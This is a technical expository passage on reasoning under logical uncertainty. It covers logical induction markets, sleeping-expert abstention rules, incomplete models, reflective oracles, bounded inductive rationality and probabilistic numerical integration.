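Under inductive coherence, a reasoner could give a remote digit of pi any credence of being a 7. The market restricts that credence, provided the digits are remote enough. On day $n$, a trader working in polynomial time can calculate the $n$th digit, so the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" should approach a dollar if that digit is a 7 and zero if it isn't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digits whose positions come from the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any exponential. In its usual version, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is too large to write out.

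Let $\varphi_n$ be the claim that the $n$th digit on this list is a 7. Assume that 7s make up a tenth of the listed digits, and that no fast rule picks out some of the digits in a way that changes this proportion. A rule here is a series of weights $w_n$ between 0 and 1 with an infinite sum, which a fast program can write as continuous functions of the prices so far. The assumption is that for every such rule,

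$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\,[\varphi_i \text{ is true}]}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i} = 0.1$$

where the bracket is 1 if $\varphi_i$ is true and 0 otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that $P_n(\varphi_n)$ then approaches 0.1.

To see why, suppose that $P_n(\varphi_n)$ fell to 6 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share in $\varphi_n$ whenever its price was at most 6 cents, and reduce its order to zero as the price rose from 6 to 8 cents. Its purchases are weights of the kind just described, so about a tenth of its shares must win. For every thousand shares, it pays at most 80 dollars and collects about 100. If the price were instead at least 14 cents on infinitely many days, a similar trader could profit by selling shares.

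The trader also has to limit its risk. If it kept buying shares before the prover settled any of them, one plausible outcome would be that they all lost, so its possible losses would grow with every purchase. It therefore holds at most one unsettled share in total and waits for the prover before it buys more. The wait may be extremely long, but the criterion sets no deadline for making money.

The price has to reflect any pattern in the digits that a fast program can find. Suppose such a program picked out some of the listed digits, and a fifth of those were 7s. Traders could profit by buying shares in the sentences that say those digits are 7s for as long as the price stayed well below 20 cents. Once the prover settles a digit, the price of the sentence about it goes to a dollar or to zero and stays near that value.

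### What else follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their other theorems in the same way, by describing a trader that would exploit any prices that broke the rule. One such rule, provability induction, requires the price $P_n(\varphi_n)$ to approach a dollar for any list of theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ that a fast program can write down, however long the proofs are. The argument is the same as the one about pi, with a frequency of 1 in place of 0.1. They compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. After Hardy has verified enough of them, he begins to trust new ones long before he could prove them.

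Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. The day-$n$ price of "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" approaches a dollar as $n$ grows, long before anyone can run the program on that input. Inductive coherence already required this. The market's prices also come to respect any linear relation between sentences that a fast program can list. For example, if an error in one program always implies that another outputs 0, the price of the 0 eventually becomes at least as high as the price of the error, minus a difference that shrinks to zero.

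Each sentence's price also converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. The limiting prices, $P_\infty$, are coherent, but they can't also satisfy the Gaifman condition.

The market price of a sentence that the axioms leave open does not converge to zero. If it did, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, spending at most a dollar in total on an unlimited number of shares. The prover never refutes the sentence, so there is always a plausible assignment under which every share is worth a dollar. The limiting price must therefore be above zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that it is at least a constant times $2^{-\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence.

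This makes the limiting prices good at ordinary induction. Add symbols to the language for a series of observations that the axioms say nothing about, and let $P_\infty(x)$ be the limiting price of the claim that the observations begin with $x$. For some positive constant $C$ and every $x$,

$$P_\infty(x) \ge C\,M(x)$$

where $M$ is Solomonoff's mixture, also known as the universal semimeasure. The limiting prices therefore never fall more than a fixed number of bits behind Solomonoff's predictions. The reverse isn't true for any constant. The limiting prices give positive probability to sequences that encode a consistent answer to every question in arithmetic, and Solomonoff's mixture gives them none. But nobody can compute the limiting prices. If a reasoner forecasts the $n$th observation from day $n$'s prices, the forecasts come from a program, and Putnam's construction defeats them like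 those of any other computable predictor.

The last group of theorems concerns a reasoner's trust in its own later prices. On any list of sentences that a fast program can write down, today's price approaches the price the reasoner expects on a given later day. If it expects a storm simulation to be priced at 90 cents next month, it should already price it at about 90 cents. Roughly, the theorem on self-trust is

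$$P_{\text{now}}(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p) \gtrsim p$$

so on learning that it will later have a credence above 0.95 in a claim, the reasoner should have a credence of at least about 0.95 now. The exact version blurs the boundary at $p$ to allow for self-referring sentences. Consider a series of sentences, each true exactly when its price on its own day is below 80 cents. Their prices approach 80 cents so closely that no fast trader can tell on which side they will fall.

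### Pricing a prediction before the computation ends

Suppose a hypothesis $H$ holds that every observation matches the output of some very slow program $q$. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a market can include bits from a webcam alongside mathematical sentences, though they leave the details to later work. In such a market, the reasoner can define a conditional price in the usual way:

$$P_n(E \mid H) = \frac{P_n(E \wedge H)}{P_n(H)}$$

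Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices conditional on a sentence satisfy the criterion for the original axioms plus that sentence. If $H$ is added as an axiom, "the 50th observation is a 1" is equivalent to "$q$ outputs 1 on input 50". Across a long list of such pairs, the prices of the two sentences conditional on $H$ become nearly equal. The price of a sentence about an unfinished computation's output can therefore serve as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

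For example, suppose $H$ is the laws of physics and $q$ is a detailed simulation of a storm. Suppose also that when a fast model predicts that a storm will hit the city, the detailed simulation eventually ends with a hit 90% of the time, and that no fast rule predicts the simulation's result better. A trader can run the fast model and, when it predicts a hit, buy shares in "the simulation ends with a hit" whenever they cost much less than 90 cents, so the price approaches 90 cents in these cases. If the storm then hits the city, physics has a likelihood of about 0.9 for the hit, even though nobody has finished the simulation. The odds in favour of physics over a rival theory that gave the hit a probability of 0.3 therefore triple.

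Manfred's puzzle about believing physics while using a simpler model therefore has an answer in this market. The simpler model takes less computation and helps to price the predictions of physics, so its successes do not count against physics. Running time does not reduce the limiting price of $H$ either, because the lower bound on that price depends only on the length of the sentence.

Pricing a long series of observations is harder. The theorems ensure that the difference between a price and its proper value shrinks to zero, but Bayes' rule depends on ratios. If the proper likelihood of the whole record is 0.002 under one hypothesis and 0.001 under another, an error of 0.01 in either price would make the comparison worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that when a sequence is unpredictable, the probability of any particular run of results falls towards zero, and conditional probabilities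 based on it need not be reasonable.

The reasoner can instead assign a probability to each observation as it arrives, given the earlier ones, and multiply these probabilities, but small errors accumulate. If every probability is 5% too low for one hypothesis and correct for its rival, the odds between them will be wrong by a factor of about 170 after a hundred observations. The criterion rules out many lasting biases of this kind on particular lists of sentences, but it doesn't limit how much credence a hypothesis can wrongly lose before traders correct them.

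Other uses need only one probability at a time. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, discusses programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A version with a limited search either finds a proof in time or does not, so it cannot represent being 80% sure that its opponent will cooperate. Levine presents logical induction as one way to give a program a graded credence about what another program will do while the search for a proof continues.

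### How long the prices take to become good

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use and call their running time abysmal. They give no figure, since the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. The search for prices alone is infeasible. If the combined trader's orders involve 100 sentences, there are about $10^{200}$ ways to price them to the nearest cent, and the algorithm needs more precise prices each day.

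Computing the prices quickly would not make them good quickly. The argument that no trader can exploit them also gives a limit on how much a trader can gain. The copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ has a weight of $2^{-k-b}$ in the combined trader, which gains at most a dollar, while the other copies lose at most 2 dollars between them. The copy can therefore gain at most

$$3 \times 2^{k+b} \text{ dollars}$$

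For the hundredth trader on the list with a budget of one dollar, this limit is about $8 \times 10^{30}$ dollars. A mistake in the prices that earned the trader one cent a day could last for nearly $10^{33}$ days without breaching it. Prices may improve much sooner, and weights that fall more slowly would give a tighter limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee anything better.

Waiting for the prover adds more delay. Suppose the prover settles the $n$th sentence on a list on day $2^n$, and the trader who bets on digits of pi starts on day 10. The trader gets its first result on day 1,024 and can then buy another share, but that bet isn't settled until day $2^{1024}$, which is about $10^{308}$. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their traders to make the proofs easy, and other traders could find mistakes faster, such as by making many tiny bets at once. Still, a trader can't learn how often slow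 simulations predict a hit until some of those simulations have finished.

No improvement to the algorithm can make it possible to compute, for every sentence and margin, a day after which the price will stay within that margin of a dollar if the sentence is a theorem. If a program could compute such days, anyone could test whether a sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price against ever smaller margins. If the sentence was a theorem, the search would eventually find a proof. If it was not, its limiting price would be below a dollar, so the price would eventually fall outside some margin after the day computed for it. The test would therefore always finish, which is impossible because no program can decide in general which sentences of arithmetic are theorems.

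Logical induction also guarantees nothing about the price of any particular sentence on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if we change all of its prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23. The criterion constrains prices on long lists of sentences much more than Demski's requirement of coherence in the limit does, but it has the same weakness for a single forecast with a deadline, since it allows any price for Thursday's storm until Thursday.

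Users also can't direct the algorithm to concentrate on the sentences they care about, such as those about Thursday's storm. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the mechanism by which prices change is "not very transparent". When the credence in a theory rises after someone derives a consequence, the price doesn't show which derivation was responsible or how much it should have counted. The 2016 paper claims only a weak solution to the problem of old evidence, since the algorithm gets better at finding patterns in old data but produces new theories only by trying every fast program.

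### Whether the practical reasoning is hidden inside the traders

A commenter on the online post *Embedded World-Models* argues that theories of this kind leave out the part of reasoning that people need help with. The commenter describes them as having two levels. The lower level is a set of strategies that somebody could carry out, which in logical induction are the polynomial-time traders. The upper level is a rule for combining all of these strategies, and it takes longer to run than any of them is allowed. A real reasoner can carry out only a lower-level strategy. If averaging several models is a good idea, for example, some lower-level strategy already does it. The commenter concludes that everything useful about practical reasoning is "hidden inside" the individual strategies, and that the theory describes only the extra benefit of a search that nobody can perform.

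The critic also denies that a good practical reasoner approximates the ideal. A strong chess player's moves may resemble those produced by consulting every possible player and weighting their advice by past results, but the player doesn't choose moves that way.

One defender replied with another example from chess. Minimax search, which examines every possible continuation to the end of the game, would play perfectly but take far too long. A program that searches only a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning plays quite well, and its design comes directly from the ideal. Another defender pointed out that ideal theories help engineers see which assumptions they have made to get a workable method, and therefore where to look when it fails.

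The critic answered that a single ideal can have many approximations, and that the ideal does not explain why some work better than others. For example, ten terms of $4(1 - \tfrac13 + \tfrac15 - \cdots)$ give 3.04, while three terms of each series in John Machin's formula for pi, $16\arctan\tfrac15 - 4\arctan\tfrac1{239}$, give 3.1416. Both converge to pi, so pi cannot explain why the second is better. Sterkenburg made a similar point about computable approximations to Solomonoff's method.

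The critic is right about the algorithm as it stands, because the theorems do not show that a shortened version would price claims about storms well. But one part of the design does not depend on an impossible search: a trader can improve the market's prices by using a single fact, such as that a sentence and its negation should together cost a dollar, without estimating anything else. In Solomonoff's method, by contrast, every program in the mixture has to predict all the data.

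Garrabrant and colleagues note that the same method of setting prices also works with a smaller set of traders, those that run in linear time, although the prices then satisfy weaker theorems. They suggest choosing a narrow subject and a collection of simple traders, then using standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. In 2016, they left open the empirical question of whether a program built this way would learn to respect logical patterns in practice.

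## Scoring hypotheses only on the predictions they make

The most direct way to avoid penalizing a hypothesis because nobody could run it is to stop requiring it to predict all the data. If the reasoner can't compute its prediction for an observation by the deadline, that observation doesn't count towards its score.

Computer scientists first studied abstention because some predictors apply only to certain cases. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues build on Avrim Blum's framework, in which each predictor works only within its own area. For example, a program that sorts news articles by topic can combine around 100,000 simple predictors, each of which applies only to articles that contain a particular word. These predictors are called specialists or sleeping experts. In *Putting Bayes to sleep*, Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth mention other reasons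 a prediction may be missing, including that an algorithm runs out of memory or takes too long.

### The abstention rule

Let $w_i$ be the weight of hypothesis $i$, where all the weights sum to 1, and let $p_i$ be the probability it gives to some outcome. Let $A$ be the set of hypotheses that make a prediction this time. The reasoner needs a forecast $p$ that averages over all the hypotheses, including those that abstain. In a rule that comes from Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, the reasoner treats each abstaining hypothesis as if it had predicted $p$ too. This looks circular, because $p$ now appears on both sides of its own definition:

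$$p = \sum_{i \in A} w_i\,p_i + \Bigl(1 - \sum_{i \in A} w_i\Bigr)\,p$$

But the equation has exactly one solution, provided that at least one hypothesis makes a prediction:

$$p = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} w_i\,p_i}{\sum_{i \in A} w_i}$$

The forecast is therefore the weighted average of the available predictions. Once the outcome is known, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by $p_i/p$. For a hypothesis that made no prediction, this factor is $p/p = 1$, so its weight stays the same. The update only redistributes weight among the hypotheses that made predictions.

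Suppose physics has a weight of 0.5 and makes no prediction about whether a storm will hit the city, while two rough models with weights of 0.25 each put the chance at 0.7 and 0.3. The forecast is their average, 0.5. If the storm hits, the rough models' weights become 0.35 and 0.15, and physics keeps its 0.5. The weight of physics has fallen relative to the better model's and risen relative to the worse one's, just as it would have if physics had also predicted 0.5.

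In the earlier example with ten events, the four predictions the reasoner could compute give odds of 10.5 to 1 for the expensive hypothesis, or a credence of about 0.91. The hypothesis makes no prediction about the other six events, so they leave that credence unchanged.

### What the rule guarantees

Each time hypothesis $i$ makes a prediction, the update multiplies its weight by $p_i/p$. No weight can exceed 1, so the product of these factors can never exceed 1 divided by the starting weight $w_i$. Taking logarithms gives

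$$\sum_{t\,:\,i \text{ predicts}} \left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p_t} - \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{i,t}}\right] \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

On the rounds where the hypothesis made a prediction, the reasoner's total log loss therefore exceeds the hypothesis's by at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$ bits. With a thousand hypotheses of equal weight, this limit is about 10 bits, however many rounds there are. Chernov and Vovk prove a similar bound for other ways of measuring error. For squared error with a thousand hypotheses, the reasoner's total exceeds the hypothesis's by at most about 3.5 points.

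The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes and every pattern of abstention. Freund and colleagues even let an adversary choose which predictors abstain on each round, but the choice has to come before the outcome. If someone could withdraw predictions afterwards, a hypothesis that always gives heads a probability of 0.9 could be scored only on the flips that landed heads.

Often no hypothesis covers every case, so Freund and colleagues compare the reasoner with combinations of predictors. Suppose one hypothesis covers only stormy days and another covers all the rest. Adding their two bounds shows that, over all days, the reasoner loses at most about 20 bits more than the pair if each hypothesis started with a weight of one in a thousand. An ordinary mixture would have to include all one million ordered pairs of hypotheses to match this.

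Koolen and colleagues use abstention to save much more computation than this. They consider data in which a few models from a large collection take turns being the best. Weighing every possible schedule of these turns is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists know of no fast method and doubt that one exists. Koolen and colleagues instead treat each pairing of a model with a timetable of predicting and abstaining as a separate specialist. There are exponentially many specialists, but with a suitable prior the calculation needs only two numbers per model.

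The timetables are not coordinated, so every changeover adds to the mixture's extra loss twice, once for the model that stops and once for the model that takes over. With 10,000 observations and 19 changeovers among three of a thousand models, the reasoner's extra loss is at most about 445 bits, compared with about 255 for the infeasible method.

The weights are less reliable as credences than as a way to combine forecasts, because they can depend on the order in which the reasoner learns of events. Suppose three hypotheses start with equal weights and two events occur. Hypothesis A gives the first event a probability of 0.5 and abstains on the second, B gives both events 0.9, and C gives both 0.1. A ends with a weight of 0.33 if the reasoner learns of the first event first, but 0.23 if the reasoner learns of the second event first. The weights differ because an abstaining hypothesis gets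 the average score at the time, which depends on what the reasoner has already learned. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same credences in either order. Order also makes no difference when there are only two hypotheses, so the figure of 0.91 does not depend on the order of the ten events.

### Programs that miss a deadline

Time-limited universal induction permanently assigns zero weight to any program that runs too long. This is one of its worst features, and abstention removes it. Under the abstention rule, the reasoner runs each program for the time allowed and uses its prediction if it finishes. If it doesn't finish, the reasoner uses the mixture's probability as that program's prediction, so the program keeps its weight for the next question.

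For every program, the resulting guarantee covers exactly the questions that the program answers in time. The product of the probabilities that the mixture gives to the correct answers to these questions is at least a fixed fraction of the program's product. This holds after any number of questions, whereas the theorems about logical induction hold only in the limit.

The method has a serious restriction when the questions are themselves about the outputs of slow programs. To update the weights, the reasoner needs the correct answers to all the earlier questions. If the $n$th answer takes $T(n)$ steps to compute and the reasoner has only $R(n)$ steps in which to forecast it, the earlier answers must fit within that time:

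$$T(1) + T(2) + \dots + T(n-1) \le R(n) < T(n)$$

This is possible if each question is vastly harder than the one before. If $T(n) = 1000^n$, computing all the earlier answers takes only about a thousandth as long as computing the next one. But if every question is a simulation of similar size, the reasoner falls further behind each time. Forecasts of observable events avoid this restriction because the answers can be observed without being computed. For example, forecasters can know by Friday where Thursday's storm went, even if nobody has finished the simulation.

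### Hypotheses as sets of probability laws

If a hypothesis must either give an exact probability or abstain, it can't express the partial result of an unfinished calculation, which may show, for example, that the probability of a storm hitting the city is between 0.6 and 0.9. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents a hypothesis with partial predictions as the set of all probability laws that meet its conditions, where each law covers the whole sequence of observations. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its laws. A hypothesis that places no condition on an observation allows every probability for it.

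MIRI's *New paper*, which announced this work, relates incomplete models to Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that can't be given a probability. Such models also suit a reasoner whose world is more complex than it is. Kosoy's example is a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before, while the other bits may follow no computable pattern. The reasoner may have no complete hypothesis that is true of this sequence, but the incomplete model "every second bit is a repeat" is true of it.

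Kosoy proves that, for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a way of forecasting that eventually respects every true model on the list. Let $F_n$ be the forecast after $n$ observations and $M_n$ the set of laws that a model allows given those observations. If the true law belongs to the model, then with probability 1,

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} d_n(F_n, M_n) = 0$$

where $d_n$ measures how far the forecast is from the nearest law in the set. The choice of $d_n$ determines how far ahead the forecasts become reliable. Several models on the list can be true at once, and the forecasts converge to all of them. The theorem holds even if the environment chooses the unconstrained observations in response to the forecasts.

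The proof adapts the market from logical induction, which Kosoy had extended beyond formal logic a few months earlier in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*. Suppose the chance of a hit is at least 0.6 according to a model, and the forecast is 0.5. A gambler can buy a share in "the storm hits" for 50 cents, and if the model is true, the share is worth at least 60 cents on average. Because the set of laws is convex, whenever the forecast lies outside the set, there is a bet with a positive expected profit under every law in it. Kosoy's forecasts limit how much any gambler can win, so if the model is true, the forecasts must move towards the set.

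For a reasoner who only needs to predict the next observation, a model that either gives an exact probability for it or gives no probability is a sleeping expert. Kosoy's models can also express partial claims that the abstention rule can't handle. For example, a model might specify only that an observation with four possible values will be odd. Another might describe a sensor that reports one of three values but has a 0.3 chance of picking its reading at random, so each reading has a probability of at least 0.1 whatever the sensor is observing.

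The theorem gives no rate of convergence for the forecasts, and Kosoy leaves the computation required out of the analysis. The theorem also doesn't assign credences to the models. Many incomplete models can be true together, so their credences need not sum to 1. A gambler's winnings are not a substitute for a credence, because if two gamblers bet on the same true regularity, one may win the money before the other has a chance to.

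### Learning a rule inside a sequence with no other pattern

Solomonoff's mixture $M$ contains every computable hypothesis, but its guarantee requires a computable law for the whole sequence. The guarantee may therefore not apply when every second bit repeats the one before it, because the other bits may follow no computable law. This limit matters for classification. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) give the example of a program that learns to read handwriting from images of characters, each followed by the correct letter. A simple rule may link each image to its letter even if no computable law describes which images arrive.

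Lattimore and colleagues prove that $M$ can fail even on the repeated bits. It fails because some programs print some data and then print nothing more. These programs make the probabilities that $M$ gives to a 0 and to a 1 add up to less than 1, and the remainder is in effect a probability that the sequence will end.

To exploit this, Lattimore and colleagues build a string by repeatedly looking for a next bit whose continuation has a weight above $2^{-n}$ and adding the opposite bit. Each step removes at least $2^{-n}$ from the remaining weight, so the process eventually stops. When it does, the two possible continuations have a combined weight of at most $2^{1-n}$. The string's own weight is much larger, because $n$ is enough to describe it. For $n = 100$, the continuations have a combined weight of at most $2^{-99}$, while the string has a weight of roughly $2^{-13}$, up to a constant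 factor. $M$ therefore gives a probability close to 1 to the sequence ending there. Joining longer and longer strings of this kind and writing every bit twice produces an endless sequence in which every second bit is a repeat, but $M$'s probability for the repeated bit never settles at 1.

The normalised version of $M$ divides the two probabilities by their sum, so they add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues prove that this version does learn the rule. More generally, suppose a program always halts, and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If it makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence, all of them correct, then the normalised probability of the correct bit converges to 1 on the occasions when the program predicts. The original $M$'s failure is therefore mild, because even where it gives the correct bit a low probability, it eventually gives the wrong bit a far lower one.

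This result is weaker than the sleeping-experts guarantee because it doesn't bound the number of errors before the predictor learns the rule, and it applies only to rules that are never wrong. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the normalised predictor also learns rules that give probabilities, such as "every second bit repeats the one before 90% of the time".

### Hypotheses that can copy the reasoner's forecast

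An abstaining hypothesis uses the mixture's own forecast, but no program in Solomonoff's mixture can do this because no program can compute $M$. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a 2026 project by Kusum, removes this obstacle with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers whether a randomised program, which may itself call the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above $p$. It answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

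The random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, in which case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. The oracle also assigns the probability that would otherwise be missing when a program never finishes.

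With such an oracle, the mixture belongs to the class of hypotheses over which it averages, so a hypothesis can copy the mixture's forecast wherever it has no prediction of its own. Kusum uses this to prove a result about incomplete models that set a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the probability that the next bit is a 1. Both bounds must be computable, and they may depend on all the bits so far. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the mixture's forecast at time $t$ to the nearest point between the bounds. For every law that respects the bounds,

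$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\right] \le \bigl(K(l,u) + C\bigr)\ln 2$$

where $K(l,u)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the two bounds and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on them. If $K(l,u) + C$ is 1,000 bits, the mixture should make at most about 35,000 forecasts, over an endless sequence, that miss the allowed range by more than 0.1.

The proof compares the mixture with a hypothesis that copies the mixture's forecast when that forecast lies within the bounds and otherwise moves it to the nearest bound. This hypothesis is in the class, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most a fixed number of bits. Each forecast outside the bounds adds to this excess on average, and forecasts further outside add more.

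Kusum's result covers a slow theory with a deadline. The reasoner runs the theory for a fixed number of steps and, if it finishes, sets both bounds to the theory's prediction. If it doesn't finish, the bounds are 0 and 1. The theorem also answers Lattimore and colleagues' question about probabilistic rules in the case of the mixture with an oracle, but Kusum notes that the question remains open for the ordinary mixture. Nobody can build a reflective oracle, although the answers of some are computable in the limit.

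### Testing hypotheses by acting on them

The abstention rule assumes that every outcome eventually becomes known. People often see only the result of the option they chose. A city that evacuates before a storm, for example, never learns what would have happened if people had stayed. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) deals with a reasoner who faces a series of such decisions. A hypothesis in this theory recommends one of the available options and promises a reward between 0 and 1. It needn't predict anything else, and it can abstain by promising 0.

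The reasoner also estimates the reward it will get from each decision. Oesterheld and colleagues call it a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the reasoner estimates, the reasoner must keep testing it by making the decisions it recommends. The reasoner may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further short of the total the hypothesis predicted.

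Suppose the reasoner must repeatedly choose between a known payment and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of pi is a 1. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises its exact value. The promise is always met, so the reasoner's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the payment. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the reasoner can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis return 0.5 on average, so the reasoner can't keep rejecting it either. The same argument applies to promises closer to 0.5, such as 0.499. The reasoner must therefore learn, without computing the digits, to take the bet when the payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above 0.5.

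Oesterheld and colleagues show that an auction can produce such a reasoner. Each hypothesis has an account, and for each decision it bids the reward it promises, up to the amount in the account. The reasoner follows the highest bidder, subtracts the bid from that bidder's account and adds the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that it can eventually bid enough to be tested again. Running the auction takes only slightly longer than running the hypotheses, and it avoids logical induction's search for stable prices.

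The theory gives no guarantee about any particular decision, and learning can be extremely slow. In one example allowance scheme from Oesterheld and colleagues, hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(n i^2)$ on round $n$. If hypothesis 100 needs to bid 0.5 to win its first test, it must save until about round $10^{2171}$. Replacing $n$ with $\sqrt{n}$ in the formula also meets their requirements and brings the first test forward to about round 6 million.

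### Abstaining on the hard cases

A hypothesis that is scored only on the predictions it makes gains little by predicting only the easy cases, because the abstention rule compares each prediction with the mixture's forecast. A forecaster who predicts dry weather only on cloudless mornings is rarely wrong, but gains almost no weight if the mixture predicts the same. If a hypothesis assigns probability 0.99 where the mixture assigns 0.98, it needs about 68 correct predictions to double its weight. A hypothesis that assigns 0.9 where the mixture assigns 0.5 nearly doubles its weight with one correct prediction.

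Someone could also look through past data for cases that a hypothesis happened to get right and propose a version that abstains on all the others. The prior has to account for this freedom. There are about $2^{138}$ ways to choose 20 cases out of 1,000, so unless the choice follows a simpler rule, the prior penalizes a typical version by about 138 bits. Correctly predicting 20 coin flips offsets only 20 of those bits.

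Abstention is a bigger problem when a hypothesis is wrong about the cases that nobody can compute. In the ten-event example, the credence would be 0.91 whatever the hypothesis implied about the six uncomputed events. If a full computation gave each of them a probability of 0.9, the credence should be 0.98. If it gave each of them 0.1, the credence should be about 0.0001. Abstention avoids the automatic penalty of entering 0.5, but it amounts to assuming that the hypothesis would have done as well as its rivals on the missing cases. A theory that fails exactly where its equations become intractable could therefore keep a high credence forever. A high credence in physics also has no effect on Thursday's forecast if physics makes no prediction for Thursday, because the forecast then comes entirely from its rivals.

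When a calculation becomes feasible for a new kind of case, the reasoner has to decide how far to trust a hypothesis that has no record there. Under the rule, the hypothesis keeps all the weight it gained from predictions about other cases. This is reasonable for a law of nature, because the same law applies to a falling stone and to the air in a storm, so successful predictions about one are evidence for the law in both. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a program that happens to finish quickly on some inputs, since it may follow quite different instructions on the others. The reasoner can split such a program into separate hypotheses for different kinds of case and weight each one by its own record.

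The auction limits the damage from misplaced trust. A hypothesis can use what it earned on easy decisions to win tests on hard ones, but every broken promise there reduces its account, and it can't keep winning once the account is empty. If it promises nothing on the hard decisions, it earns nothing from them. If a hypothesis promises more on hard decisions than the reasoner estimates, the reasoner can reject it only by continuing to test it. This works only if the hypothesis can produce a recommendation in time.

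A reasoner can also compute some of the missing predictions after the deadline, but it should choose them at random, because choosing them with the outcomes in view would bring back the problem of withdrawn predictions. Suppose a theory abstained on 10,000 observations, and the reasoner later computes its predictions for 100 of them. If the theory beats its rival on those 100 by an average of 0.3 bits per observation, with a standard deviation of 1 bit, its estimated advantage over all 10,000 is 3,000 bits, give or take about 1,000. The exact credence remains uncertain, but the data clearly favour the theory. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a storm takes too much computation for even one such check, so the reasoner has to rely on the theory's record in simpler systems.

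## Uncertainty about numerical results and expensive simulators

Scoring a theory only on calculations that have been finished ignores approximate results. To forecast a storm, for example, a weather service can solve the equations of air flow on a grid of points several kilometres apart. The result is evidence about what the equations predict, even though it doesn't match their prediction exactly.

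Probabilistic numerics is the study of numerical methods that return a probability distribution over the exact answer as well as a best estimate. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015), in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, illustrate the idea with the integral

$$F = \int_{-3}^{3} \exp\left[-\sin^2(3x) - x^2\right] dx$$

A computer can evaluate this function at any point in nanoseconds, but $F$ has no simple formula, and a program can evaluate the function at only finitely many points. Those values leave $F$ uncertain, much as a sample leaves a population's average uncertain. $F$ is no more random than a remote digit of pi. *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (Cockayne, Oates and colleagues, 2017) treats the probabilities assigned to $F$ as a measure of missing knowledge, as statisticians do for any fixed but unknown quantity.

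### Deriving the trapezoid rule from a prior

To infer an integral from a few values of a function, the reasoner needs a prior over functions. A simple choice is Brownian motion, a random path whose change over a stretch of length $h$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $h$, independent of its changes elsewhere.

Suppose the reasoner knows the function's values at both ends of an interval of width $h$. Under this prior, the expected path between them is a straight line. The actual path deviates from the line, and the deviations at distances $s$ and $t$ from the left end have covariance $\min(s,t) - st/h$. The expected integral over the interval is therefore the area under the line, and its variance is

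$$\int_0^h\!\!\int_0^h \left[\min(s,t) - \frac{st}{h}\right] ds\,dt = \frac{h^3}{3} - \frac{h^3}{4} = \frac{h^3}{12}$$

Adding up the areas under the lines gives the trapezoid rule. Given the values at the ends of the intervals, the deviations in different intervals are independent, so their variances also add up. With ten intervals on a range of length 1, the total variance is $10 \times 0.1^3/12$, about 0.00083, and the standard deviation is about 0.029. Cockayne and colleagues credit this example to Sul'din's work in 1959. Using a prior over functions to estimate an integral is called Bayesian quadrature, and other priors lead to other established rules.

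### Making the error bars match the errors

*Probabilistic Integration* (Briol, Oates and colleagues, 2017) points out that the standard deviation, here 0.029, depends only on the prior and the evaluation points, not on the function's values, so it is a reliable measure of uncertainty only if the prior suits the function. A Brownian prior assumes an extremely jagged function. If the function is smooth, doubling the number of intervals cuts the trapezoid rule's error to about a quarter but only halves the standard deviation.

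One remedy is to multiply the prior's variance by a scale factor estimated from the function's values. This widens or narrows the error bars without changing the estimate of the integral. *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to choose the factor. Maximum likelihood picks the factor that makes the observed values most probable. Cross-validation hides each value in turn, predicts it from the others, and picks the factor that makes the squared errors match their predicted variances on average. Naslidnyk and colleagues prove that, as the number of points grows, cross-validation can keep the error bars matched to the size of the errors for smoother functions than maximum likelihood can.

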